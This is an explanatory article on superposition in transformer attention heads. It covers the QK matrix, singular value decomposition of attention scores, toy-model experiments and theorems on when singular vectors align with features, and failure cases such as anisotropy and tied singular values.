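# Feature superposition in attention heads when features outnumber head dimensions

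## What an attention head computes and how many directions it has

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The head scores the tokens so far by their relevance to the current one and copies information from those with high scores. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a first name", that the model represents as a direction, or a small subspace, in its internal vectors. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

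Superposition is relevant to attention heads because a head often compares tokens in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the model around it may hold many thousands of features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, would like to list the features that a given head responds to. Several groups have tried to read that list off the head's weights, with one direction per feature. Understanding how this approach could succeed or fail requires the arithmetic of a head.

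### Queries, keys and values

Every token in a transformer carries a vector of D numbers, called the residual stream, where D ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers exchange information through linear maps into and out of it.

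A head has three matrices that shrink a residual vector from D numbers to H, the head dimension. The head computes a query W_Q r from the current token's residual vector r, and a key W_K s and a value W_V s from the residual vector s of each token it might attend to. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. (Implementations usually divide this by the square root of H, a constant that one can fold into the weights.) Softmax then exponentiates the scores of all candidate tokens and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, uses a fourth matrix, W_O, to expand the result back to D numbers, and adds it to the residual stream. Heads in one layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so it makes sense to look at one at a time.

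Multiplying out the score gives

(W_Q r)^T (W_K s) = r^T W_Q^T W_K s = r^T Ω s, with Ω = W_Q^T W_K.

Ω is the D by D QK matrix, and it determines where the head attends. The other product, W_O W_V, is the OV matrix, and it determines what the head copies from there. No one runs a model this way because the large matrices waste computation, but the result is identical, and where the head attends can be analyzed separately from what it copies.

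A head that responds to rhyme shows how the QK and OV sides do different jobs. In *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Only the QK side handles the rhyme, through an interaction between a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side just copies, turning "this is a line break" into "produce a line break".

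Adding the same number to every score before the softmax leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A full explanation of one token's score is therefore not enough to explain why the head attended to that token rather than another.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Ω has rank at most H because it acts in two steps. W_K first maps s to H numbers, and W_Q^T then uses them as coefficients in a sum of its H columns, so the output is always a combination of the same H vectors. At least D − H independent directions of s therefore have no effect on the score, and the same holds for r. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that researchers often study, has D = 768 and H = 64, so at least 704 independent directions on each side have no effect on a head's score. Two tokens that differ only along those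 directions get exactly the same score. The OV matrix also has rank at most H, for the same reason.

### The singular value decomposition of a score

The H coordinates of a query have no individual meaning. For any invertible H by H matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with the inverse transpose of M times W_K leaves Ω unchanged. This replacement can change every coordinate of a query, but the head behaves as before, so a useful description of the head has to depend on Ω alone.

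The singular value decomposition is one. It writes any matrix of rank at most H as a sum of H simple pieces, Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T. The left singular vectors u_k have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the right singular vectors v_k. The singular values σ_k are non-negative and, by convention, run from largest to smallest. Substituting this into the score gives

r^T Ω s = Σ_k (r·u_k) σ_k (v_k·s).

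Term k is the product of three numbers: the query token's component along u_k, a fixed gain σ_k, and the key token's component along v_k. The term is zero if either component is zero. From here on, "singular direction" means u_k, v_k and σ_k together. Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged, so the sign of either vector alone carries no information.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. In those models, Ω depends on the distance between the tokens, so the formula holds for one distance at a time.

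*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) writes attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku as sums over pairs of features, one on the query token and one on the key token. In one example, the prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model supplies "Sue". Two interactions stood out in the heads responsible. A "Mary" feature on the query token interacted with a "token after Mary" feature on the key token, and an "aunt or uncle's name" feature interacted with its own counterpart. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "aunt or uncle's name", were weak.

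As a small example, take a made-up head with D = 3 and H = 2. The three coordinates of the residual stream stand for "Mary", "after Mary" and "aunt's name". W_Q has rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and W_K has rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Ω then has a 3 in row 1, column 2, a 2 in row 3, column 3, and zeros elsewhere. Its larger singular value is 3, with "Mary" as the left vector and "after Mary" as the right vector. The smaller is 2, with "aunt's name" on both sides. For a query token that is both "Mary" and an aunt's name, r = (1, 0, 1), four candidate keys get the following scores.

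| Key token | Features present | Term with σ = 3 | Term with σ = 2 | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" in "Aunt Mary Sue" | after Mary, aunt's name | 3 | 2 | 5 | 84% |
| "Jones" in "Mary Jones" | after Mary | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" | aunt's name | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| "loved" | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

In this head each singular direction stands for one feature pair, and the terms of the score show which pairs are present.

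If H were 1 in this example, Ω would be a single piece σ u v^T. The product of the two wanted scores (3 × 2 = 6) would then have to equal the product of the two cross scores, because both products contain the same four dot products. Neither cross score could be zero. If they were equal, each would be about 2.4, and a query for "Mary" would score an unrelated aunt almost as highly as the token after "Mary". Two pairs with different features on both sides therefore need two dimensions. Pairs that share a feature can need fewer. For example, one query-side feature that matches ten key-side features takes up a single dimension, with the sum of the ten as its right vector.

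Kamath and colleagues say that describing only two interactions is a drastic simplification, even for this one prompt. They saw several more, including a constant query-side term that favours name tokens of any kind.

### Features as directions, and how they share dimensions

In the made-up head, each feature had its own coordinate. Features in trained models generally don't, and the usual working assumption about these models is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state that there are fixed directions w_1, …, w_N such that the activation vector for any input is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in that input. The strengths can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text; only the step from strengths to vector is linear. The best-known support comes from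 word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

The number of features, N, can exceed the number of dimensions, D. At most D directions can be mutually perpendicular, so when N is greater than D, some features must overlap, and a measurement along one direction also picks up a share of the others, called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store features in overlapping directions under some conditions, despite the interference. They trained a network to compress a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and then recover the list, using the same matrix for both steps, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions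 and dense inputs, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network also stored the extra features, in overlapping directions.

The smallest case stores two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so the stored number is the strength of one minus the strength of the other. If only one feature is on, the sign of the number shows which, and a ReLU recovers that feature exactly. Recovery fails only when both are on and cancel. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for two independent on-off features, each on with probability p. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p shrinks. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are.

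Opposite pairs like this, called antipodal pairs, appear in larger toy models over a wide range of sparsity. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained the same sort of network with 20 features in 10 dimensions and got ten antipodal pairs, one per dimension. This arrangement is isotropic, meaning that the features spread equally over all directions. In matrix terms, W W^T is a multiple of the identity, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The arrangement also minimizes the total squared overlap between features. For N unit vectors in D dimensions, the squared overlaps sum to at least N(N − D)/D, counting each pair in both orders. For 20 vectors in 10 dimensions the minimum is 20, which ten antipodal pairs reach.

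It is less certain how much of this carries over to language models. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) calls it very unclear what to generalize to real networks, and the regular shapes it reports, such as pentagons and tetrahedra, may partly result from its set-up. A more specific worry for heads is that their scores have no equivalent of the ReLU, which made antipodal storage work by removing the interference. The quantity r·u_k is a linear readout of the residual stream, so any overlap between u_k and an irrelevant feature goes into the score in full. Softmax acts afterwards on the total, so it cannot remove an individual feature's interference from a score.

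GPT-2 small gives an idea of the crowding. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 12 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary is 32 times the model's width, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists 24,576 entries for the first layer. That makes 384 entries for each of a head's 64 dimensions, and some 600 million possible pairs of a query-side and a key-side entry. Larger models have larger dictionaries. The one that Luger and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million features. These figures are not counts of the models' true features, because Bloom chose the factor of 32 and such dictionaries can split one feature into several entries.

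On average, between 12 and 71 dictionary entries are active on a token, depending on the layer. By the overlap bound above, 24,576 unit vectors have a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 0.036 in 768 dimensions and at least 0.125 in 64. If 71 equally strong features are active with random signs, their combined interference on any one readout is about 0.3 of a feature's own signal in the residual stream, which is tolerable. In a 64-dimensional space that carried the whole dictionary at full length, it would be about 1.05, as large as the signal. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that no head can respond to everything in the residual stream. Most features have to lie in directions the head ignores. Whether a head runs short of dimensions therefore depends on P, the number of feature pairs whose joint presence should make it attend.

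### Three meanings of superposition, and polysemanticity

The word "superposition" now covers three situations in writing on attention, and they do not imply one another.

One kind of superposition is the overlap of features in the residual stream, where the number of features, N, exceeds the number of dimensions, D. This overlap is a property of the model's representation and does not involve any particular head.

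Another is crowding inside a single head, which happens when there are more feature pairs of interest than the head has dimensions (P > H). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports it in a toy model whose head has to match tokens on two hidden variables. The head splits the variables into independent components when it has enough dimensions for both, but otherwise compresses them into the same dimensions, where they interact. Crowding in the head and overlap in the residual stream can occur separately. In one experiment by Franco and colleagues, 20 features overlap in a residual stream of width 10, while the head, also of dimension 10, has only one pair to match. Conversely, a model with 500 perpendicular features in 768 dimensions could contain a 64-dimensional head with 100 pairs to match.

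In the remaining sense, used in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, "attention head superposition" means that one computation is spread over two or more heads, so that none of them makes sense alone. Researchers have not settled whether trained language models do this. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence for it in *Progress on Attention*, but Luger and colleagues later wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real model.

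Polysemanticity is the observation that one unit, a neuron or a head, responds to unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that researchers and funders often conflate the two, and lists ways polysemanticity can arise without superposition. The simplest is a rotation. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The features still don't overlap, and reversing the rotation recovers them fully.

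Unlike a neuron, an attention head can be polysemantic because it keeps unrelated behaviors in separate output directions. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviors. It attends from the second half of a split year to the first ("776" to "1"), from the end of a long word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret"), and from one line break to an earlier one. A neuron writes to a single output direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which is already superposition. A head writes to up to H directions, so if its behaviors use separate ones, later layers can tell them apart from that head alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head uses separate directions or superposition. If it uses separate directions, it is polysemantic only because the head is the wrong unit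 to analyze, and a smaller unit might have a single function.

### The single-direction reading

The obvious candidate for a smaller unit is the singular direction. Several studies of trained models have reported that features a head uses tend to align with its singular vectors, meaning that their cosine similarity is near 1 or −1. Franco and colleagues, who set out to explain these reports, give two reasons to find the alignment surprising. First, there is no evident reason for any singular vector to match any feature. Second, several features can match at once only if they are nearly perpendicular to one another, since singular vectors always are.

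The algebra does not guarantee any of this. Suppose we tilt the "aunt's name" direction in the three-dimensional head until its cosine with "after Mary" is 0.6, and build Ω as before, from 3 times the "Mary" pair plus 2 times the "aunt" pair. A query for "Mary" alone now gives any aunt's name a score of 1.8 instead of zero. The decomposition still returns two perpendicular directions on each side. But the top left singular vector has a cosine of 0.89 with "Mary" and 0.46 with "aunt's name", and the matching right singular vector has a cosine of 0.97 with "after Mary" and 0.76 with "aunt's name". Someone who labelled that left singular vector "Mary" would be partly right, but the decomposition alone would not reveal the mixture.

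The single-direction reading is attractive because a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 singular directions, which anyone can compute from the weights in moments, whereas a dictionary of 24,576 entries has to be trained. The reading holds for the k-th singular direction of a head if three conditions are met. First, u_k points along one query-side feature (or, where tokens differ only on the key side, v_k points along one key-side feature). Second, the other singular vector points along the feature that the head matches with it. Third, term k of the score is large when both features are present and small otherwise. Whether these conditions hold depends on what training produces, so the reading can be true of one head and false of another, or true of a head's top ten directions and false of the rest. If a head has more than H separate pairs of features to match, the pairs cannot each have their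 own direction.

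## Why singular directions line up with features when the head has room

A head has room when the number of feature pairs it must match, P, is no larger than its dimension, H. Each pair could then have its own singular direction, although the algebra does not require it. We don't know the true features of a language model, so we can't check directly whether its heads work this way. Franco and colleagues instead trained a model small enough that they could see both the features and the singular vectors, then proved theorems about simplified versions of it.

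### A small model with one attention head

The analysis starts from the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. Each of the N features is present on a token with probability p, independently of the others, and has a random strength between 0 and 1 when present. The token's vector is r = Wf, where f lists the strengths and the columns of W are the feature directions w_1, …, w_N. The autoencoder estimates the strengths as ReLU(W^T r + b), where b is a list of learned offsets. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of this estimate.

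Franco and colleagues added an attention head that compares one query token with m key tokens (four by default) using the usual score r^T Ω s and softmax. The head copies nothing, so it has no OV matrix.

A table T sets the head's task. The entry T_ij is the amount that the target score rises when feature i is in the query token and feature j is in the key token, both at full strength:

target score(r, s) = Σ_ij T_ij f_i^(r) f_j^(s).

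Nearly all entries are zero, and the nonzero ones mark the feature pairs of interest. A softmax over the target scores gives target attention weights, and the attention loss is the cross-entropy between these and the head's attention weights. The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus λ times the attention loss.

Training adjusts W, W_Q and W_K together, so the feature directions can change as well as the head's weights. The target scores depend on the features' true strengths, but the head receives only the vectors r and s, in which the features may overlap.

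This design assumes that a head attends because of particular feature pairs. The experiment can show where such a head stores those pairs, but not that heads in language models attend for this reason.

### What training produces

The simplest run has 20 features, D = 10 and H = 10, with one pair of interest, so T_12 = 1 and every other entry of T is zero. After training, w_1 lines up with the top left singular vector and w_2 with the top right one. Only one of the ten singular values is large, so the head uses one dimension for the pair.

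Without a head, the features form ten antipodal pairs. Adding the head puts w_1 and w_2 at right angles to all the others, and the remaining 18 features share the other eight dimensions.

A larger run has 100 features in 50 dimensions. Forty of the features form 20 pairs of interest, with targets that fall in steps of one from 26 to 7. All 40 line up with singular vectors, and the singular values follow the targets. The features of interest are again perpendicular to the rest. If the 40 are also perpendicular to one another, the other 60 must fit in the remaining ten dimensions.

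Franco and colleagues tracked a run with 20 features, ten dimensions and four pairs. The first left singular vector settled around step 1,500 of 10,000, after turning towards a feature that hardly moved. The second kept turning until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly. The remaining pairs followed in order of their targets. Alignment therefore comes from both the singular vectors and the features moving.

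In a model with four pairs and targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15, alignment persisted when the settings were varied one at a time. It held as λ changed over two orders of magnitude, as N ranged from 10 to 30, and as H fell from 10 down to 4, which left the head no spare dimension. It also held across several context lengths and five random seeds.

It failed when features became rare, at probabilities p of about 0.038 and below. A batch contains 1,024 combinations of a query and a key, and a given feature pair appears in a fraction p² of them. That is about 277 at the default p of 0.52, but only 1.5 at 0.038. Franco and colleagues explain that the pair then appears too rarely for the model to optimize for it.

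If they are right, the threshold depends on the amount of training and does not carry over to language models. The average entry in the GPT-2 small dictionaries is active on at most 0.3% of tokens, far below the threshold, but GPT-2 trained on billions of tokens. This explanation is somewhat doubtful because Franco and colleagues trained each model until its results stabilized, so more steps might not have helped. The default setting also differs from a language model because its features are active much more often. An average token contains about ten of the 20 features, so the head almost never receives a feature by itself.

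### Why a single pair aligns

Franco and colleagues first give an informal argument. For the head to pick out w_1 in the query and w_2 in the key, w_1^T Ω w_2 must be large, which pulls Ω w_2 towards w_1. The score must stay small when any other feature replaces w_1, so nothing pulls Ω w_2 towards the others. By the same reasoning, Ω^T w_1 points towards w_2. Applying Ω and then Ω^T to w_2 therefore gives back a multiple of w_2, which makes w_2 a right singular vector of Ω.

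Their Theorem 1 makes this exact, and shows that "towards w_1" needs a correction when features overlap. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in query tokens, and the columns of Y those that can appear in key tokens, all of length 1. The pair of interest is x_1 and y_1. Suppose the head reads the query token along some direction a. Its response to x_1 is a·x_1, and its squared responses to all the features add up to

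Σ_i (a·x_i)² = a^T Σ_X a, where Σ_X = X X^T.

The direction that gives x_1 the largest share of this total is Σ_X^-1 x_1, which generally differs from x_1 because it tilts away from features that overlap with x_1. For example, take two features in a plane, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Here Σ_X^-1 x_1 = (1, −0.75). This direction is perpendicular to x_2, so x_2 doesn't affect the reading, but its cosine with x_1 is only 0.8.

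The theorem's target takes the same form on both sides. Ideally, the head would score 1 for x_1 with y_1 and 0 for every other combination. In matrix form, X^T Ω Y = e_1 e_1^T, where the right-hand side is an N by N matrix with a 1 in its first corner and zeros elsewhere. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no Ω satisfies all N² equations. Multiplying by X on the left and by Y^T on the right gives the equation for the closest fit in the least-squares sense:

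Σ_X Ω Σ_Y = x_1 y_1^T, so Ω = (Σ_X^-1 x_1)(Σ_Y^-1 y_1)^T.

This matrix is a column times a row, so its rank is 1. Its left singular vector is proportional to Σ_X^-1 x_1 and its right singular vector to Σ_Y^-1 y_1.

Franco and colleagues multiply this matrix by a positive constant to get a "teacher", Ω_T, whose attention weights are the training targets. The proof that the trained head ends up with the same matrix treats each token as a sum of randomly chosen features at full strength, and it has three steps.

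1. The cross-entropy is smallest when the head's attention weights equal the teacher's on every input.
2. Equal softmax weights mean that the two sets of scores differ only by a constant shared by all keys. Subtracting the score of the first key removes the constant, which leaves r^T (Ω − Ω_T)(s_j − s_1) = 0.
3. This equation holds for every combination of tokens that can occur. The queries vary in all D directions, and so do the differences between keys, so Ω − Ω_T must be zero.

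Corollary 1 covers isotropic features. In that case Σ_X is a multiple of the identity, so Σ_X^-1 x_1 points exactly along x_1, and likewise for y_1. The total response a^T Σ_X a is then the same in every direction, and tilting the detector gains nothing. (Theorem 2 bounds the error when features are close to isotropic.)

The result can hold without isotropy, because Σ_X^-1 x_1 is parallel to x_1 whenever x_1 is an eigenvector of Σ_X, meaning that Σ_X scales x_1 without changing its direction. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is common in the autoencoder without a head. The paper assigns each feature a share of a dimension, such as 1 if the feature has a dimension to itself or 1/2 if it belongs to an antipodal pair. It proves that if the shares add up to the number of dimensions, every feature is an eigenvector of W W^T. In 3,200 training runs,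 the sum came close to that number, with a slight shortfall when features were very sparse. This has been verified only in toy models.

The simplest such eigenvector is a feature orthogonal to all the others, because Σ_X leaves it unchanged. The features of interest in the trained toy model are orthogonal in this way, so their alignment does not depend on how the remaining features are arranged.

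Theorem 1 explains less than it may seem to, because the rank of 1 comes from the choice of teacher. The proof shows that a head trained to match the attention weights of some matrix will recover that matrix. In the experiments, the targets instead come from the true feature strengths, and generally no matrix reproduces these targets exactly while the features overlap. The two kinds of target agree once x_1 and y_1 are each perpendicular to the other features on their side, because the head can then read their strengths without error. The theorem therefore describes the model well at the end of training, but it assumes the perpendicularity that training had to produce.

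### From one pair to several

Nothing in the proof uses the teacher's rank, so the same three steps work for a teacher that matches several pairs, as long as its rank is at most H. For isotropic features, the least-squares teacher is then a multiple of

T_1 x_1 y_1^T + T_2 x_2 y_2^T + …,

where T_i is the target for pair i. This sum has the form of a singular value decomposition, but it is one only if the x's are perpendicular to one another and the y's are too. Isotropy does not guarantee that. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane are isotropic. Suppose two of them belong to pairs with targets of 3 and 2, and the key side has the same arrangement. The second query-side feature then has a cosine of 0.64 with the second left singular vector and 0.77 with the first. Someone reading features off the singular vectors would assign it to the wrong direction.

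Franco and colleagues say that alignment itself does not require features to be orthogonal, but this is true only for a single pair.

When the features of interest are perpendicular, the singular values are proportional to the targets, as in the run with 20 pairs. All the runs with several pairs use graded targets, which keep the singular values distinct. If the targets were equal, the decomposition could return mixtures of the pairs even if the head had learned each pair perfectly.

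Grading also helps to explain why the pairs align one after another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks whose output depends on a product of two trained matrices, as a head's score does. For uncorrelated inputs, squared error and suitable starting weights, they found that each singular direction of the product grows independently. If its target strength is s, its current strength a follows

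τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Growth is slow while a is near zero, then accelerates, and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong directions first.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyzes a stage of transformer training in which the query and key matrices are still small and the other weights can be treated as fixed. It proves that, after rescaling, both matrices approach rank 1 if the matrix driving their growth has a single largest singular value.

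The linear theory predicts the order in which the toy model learns the directions, but not the timing. If four positive targets fall in equal steps, the second is more than two-thirds of the first, so the second direction should take less than 1.5 times as long to learn as the first. In the run described above, it took about 2.7 times as long (4,000 steps versus 1,500). The difference is unsurprising, since the toy model has a softmax, a different loss, a decaying learning rate and features that move.

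The order may also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports experiments in which a head's query and key matrices, trained with ordinary gradient descent, learn much as a linear network does. It also shows that linear networks no longer learn one direction at a time under a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that gives all singular directions of an update equal size, and suggests that attention heads are also prone to losing this order.

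Franco and colleagues trained with AdamW, so their runs do not show whether several pairs still align under Muon. The choice of optimizer does not affect Theorem 1, because the theorem describes the minimum of the loss, not how training reaches it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the link between this kind of stepwise learning and head specialization is not yet fully established for realistic transformers.

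### Why the features of interest move to right angles

Franco and colleagues propose that features of interest become perpendicular to the rest because overlap raises the reconstruction loss. They support this with Theorem 3, which reverses the set-up of Theorem 1 by keeping Ω fixed and letting the features move.

The theorem covers two feature pairs, (x_1, y_1) and (x_2, y_2), with exactly one feature per token. Ω has two singular directions with unequal singular values, σ_1 and σ_2, and the first pair already lies along the first direction. The vectors x_2 and y_2 can be any unit vectors. The loss is the attention loss for the queries x_1 and x_2, each attending over the keys y_1 and y_2, plus a penalty of (μ/2)(y_1·y_2)² for overlap between the key-side features.

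At the optimum, the penalty cannot exceed the extra attention loss from a perpendicular arrangement, since otherwise switching to it would lower the total. So if some perpendicular arrangement adds no attention loss, y_1 and y_2 must be exactly perpendicular. If every such arrangement adds some, their overlap still shrinks towards zero as μ grows.

This narrow result covers only y_2 and y_1, so it leaves out the many features that the head ignores. It also doesn't account for Ω and the features changing together during training.

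The penalty also differs from the toy model's reconstruction loss because it squares the overlap, so it treats negative and positive overlaps of the same size equally. In the autoencoder, the ReLU keeps the loss from antipodal pairs low, so the reconstruction loss cannot by itself explain why adding a head breaks up some of these pairs.

The attention loss offers a more direct explanation. Suppose x_1 and y_1 each had an antipodal partner. A query containing x_1's partner would give a reading of −1 where x_1 gives 1, and a key containing y_1's partner would give −1 where y_1 gives 1. The score multiplies the two readings, and −1 times −1 is 1, so the head would attend to this unrelated pair as strongly as to the pair of interest. The head has no ReLU to remove the error, and changing Ω does not help because any linear reading of x_1 gives the opposite value for its partner, so the features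 themselves have to move.

The same pressure exists in Theorem 3's setting. For the query x_1, the score of y_1 exceeds that of y_2 by σ_1(1 − y_1·y_2). If the target gap is σ_1, the gap two perfectly separate pairs would give, then the overlap y_1·y_2 must be zero to meet it, even without a penalty.

Both losses probably contribute. Making x_1 share a dimension raises the attention loss, but the reconstruction loss still determines how the other features pack into the remaining space. Elhage and colleagues observed a similar division in the autoencoder when features differed in importance. As they made the features sparser, the most important ones kept their own dimensions after less important ones had gone into superposition. An attention task in effect makes its features more important. A run in which only the reconstruction loss could move the features would separate the two explanations.

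Either way, the toy model has room for these right angles because it has only one head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, all reading the same 768-dimensional residual stream. Together they have 768 left and 768 right singular vectors. If each stood for a different feature, one layer would have 1,536 features of interest, twice as many as could be perpendicular to one another. A language model therefore cannot give every such feature its own dimension unless its heads share features or leave many singular directions unused. The features that a single head uses could still be nearly perpendicular to one another, but they would overlap with features that other heads use.

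## Conditions that weaken the match: correlated features, tied singular values and position

If heads in the same layer use overlapping features, the right angles that produced clean alignment in the toy model are no longer guaranteed, so the singular vectors that Theorem 1 predicts can differ from the features. Alignment can also fail for reasons unrelated to overlap: nearly equal singular values make the singular vectors unstable, and many models encode position in a way that gives a head a different Ω at each distance. All of these problems can occur even in a head that has enough dimensions for its pairs.

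### Correlated features

"Correlated" here describes the directions of features, not how often they occur together. Features can occur independently and still point in similar directions in the residual stream, so that a few directions carry much more than their share. Researchers call this anisotropy.

Theorem 2 of Franco and colleagues covers features that are slightly anisotropic. It writes

Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) and Σ_Y = (N/D)(I + E_Y).

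Isotropic features of length 1 would give exactly N/D times the identity, so E_X and E_Y hold the deviations. The size of a deviation, ‖E_X‖, is the largest factor by which E_X stretches any vector. The theorem requires both sizes to be below 1/2 and combines them into

τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖.

If τ is below 1, the sine of the angle between u_1 and x_1 is less than τ/(1 − τ), and the same bound holds for v_1 and y_1.

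If the deviation is c on both sides, τ = 4c² + 4c. The bound allows an angle of up to 15 degrees at c = 0.05 and up to 52 degrees at c = 0.1. Once τ reaches 1/2, at c ≈ 0.11, the bound no longer restricts the angle, because no sine exceeds 1.

The range is narrow partly because the proof treats the deviation as a general perturbation of the matrix. Theorem 1 gives the exact singular vectors, so the Kantorovich inequality, which limits how far a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues can turn a vector, bounds the sine of the angle by c for any c below 1. At c = 0.05, this lowers the bound on the angle from 15 degrees to 3.

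Neither bound comes close to covering GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues computed E_X from Bloom's sparse autoencoder dictionaries and found sizes between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. At 55, one of the 768 directions carries about 7% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.13% for an average direction. Split features, which appear as several similar entries, would exaggerate this bunching, but even in the most favorable layer they would have to exaggerate it about ninetyfold for Theorem 2 to apply.

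Franco and colleagues therefore tested larger deviations. They froze the features of a toy model with N = 20 and D = H = 10, and trained only the head, on four pairs. The features started out isotropic, with the eight features of interest perpendicular to all the others. They then stretched the whole set along one random direction at a time, for five directions and values of c up to 50. The mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the maximum measured in GPT-2.

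This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each feature's score is its best match among all ten singular vectors on its side, including any that the head barely uses, and a random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.61 on average. Two features may also have the same singular vector as their best match, and the stretching makes this more likely. At c = 50, two features that were orthogonal before the stretching, each with a typical component along the stretched direction, have a cosine of about 0.83 or −0.83 afterward. For a head with only one such pair, Theorem 1 predicts a cosine of only 0.43 between the feature and the singular vector that detects it. The experiment also distorts the features along only one direction, whereas a language model's features could bunch along many.

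By Theorem 1, u_1 is proportional to Σ_X^-1 x_1, so multiplying it by Σ_X recovers a multiple of x_1. This correction significantly improved the alignment in the frozen-feature experiment. It is exact for one pair. With several overlapping pairs, it makes more sense to compute Σ_X Ω Σ_Y and decompose the result. For the least-squares head, that product is the same plain sum of pairs as in the isotropic case, so decomposing it separates the pairs only if their features are perpendicular.

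The correction requires an estimate of Σ_X, which can come from a dictionary or from the covariance of the activations. The latter equals Σ_X times a constant if the features are independent, equally frequent and either on or off. Real features vary in frequency and strength, so the activation covariance gives extra weight to common, strong ones.

With either estimate, the most informative check is the cosine between a candidate feature x and Σ_X^-1 x. If it is close to 1, anisotropy hardly affects that feature, however large ‖E_X‖ is. A feature perpendicular to all the crowded directions can have a cosine close to 1 even in a layer where ‖E_X‖ is 55.

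A singular vector might also follow a crowded direction instead of a feature, a possibility that Franco and colleagues leave open. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports a strong overlap between the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices and the eigenvectors of the activation covariance. That result concerns individual matrices, such as the query and key matrices, and may not carry over to their product Ω. Still, comparing u_k with the leading eigenvectors takes little compute. A close match would cast doubt on reading u_k as a feature, because under Theorem 1 a detector should tilt away from crowded directions.

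### Tied singular values

Suppose two singular values of Ω both equal σ. Their part of the matrix is σ(u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T). Now rotate both pairs of vectors by the same angle θ:

u_1' = cos θ u_1 + sin θ u_2, u_2' = −sin θ u_1 + cos θ u_2,

and likewise for v_1' and v_2'. Multiplying out, the cross terms cancel, and σ(u_1' v_1'^T + u_2' v_2'^T) is the same matrix as before. In matrix terms, the 2 by 2 block of singular values is σ times the identity, and a rotation R on one side cancels its transpose on the other, because R R^T = I. *σ-PCA* (2023) calls this a "subspace rotational indeterminacy". It is more serious than the ambiguity of sign, since every angle gives an equally valid decomposition and at most a few of them line up with the features.

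Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties cause almost the same problem. Suppose the "Mary" pair in the made-up head keeps its strength of 3, and each of the two cross combinations between the "Mary" and "aunt" pairs gets a score of 0.01. If all the features are perpendicular, the effect of these cross scores on the top singular vectors depends on the strength of the "aunt" pair.

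| Strength of "aunt" pair | Gap | Tilt of top left vector | Cosine with "Mary" | Cosine with "aunt's name" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6° | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2.98 | 0.02 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |

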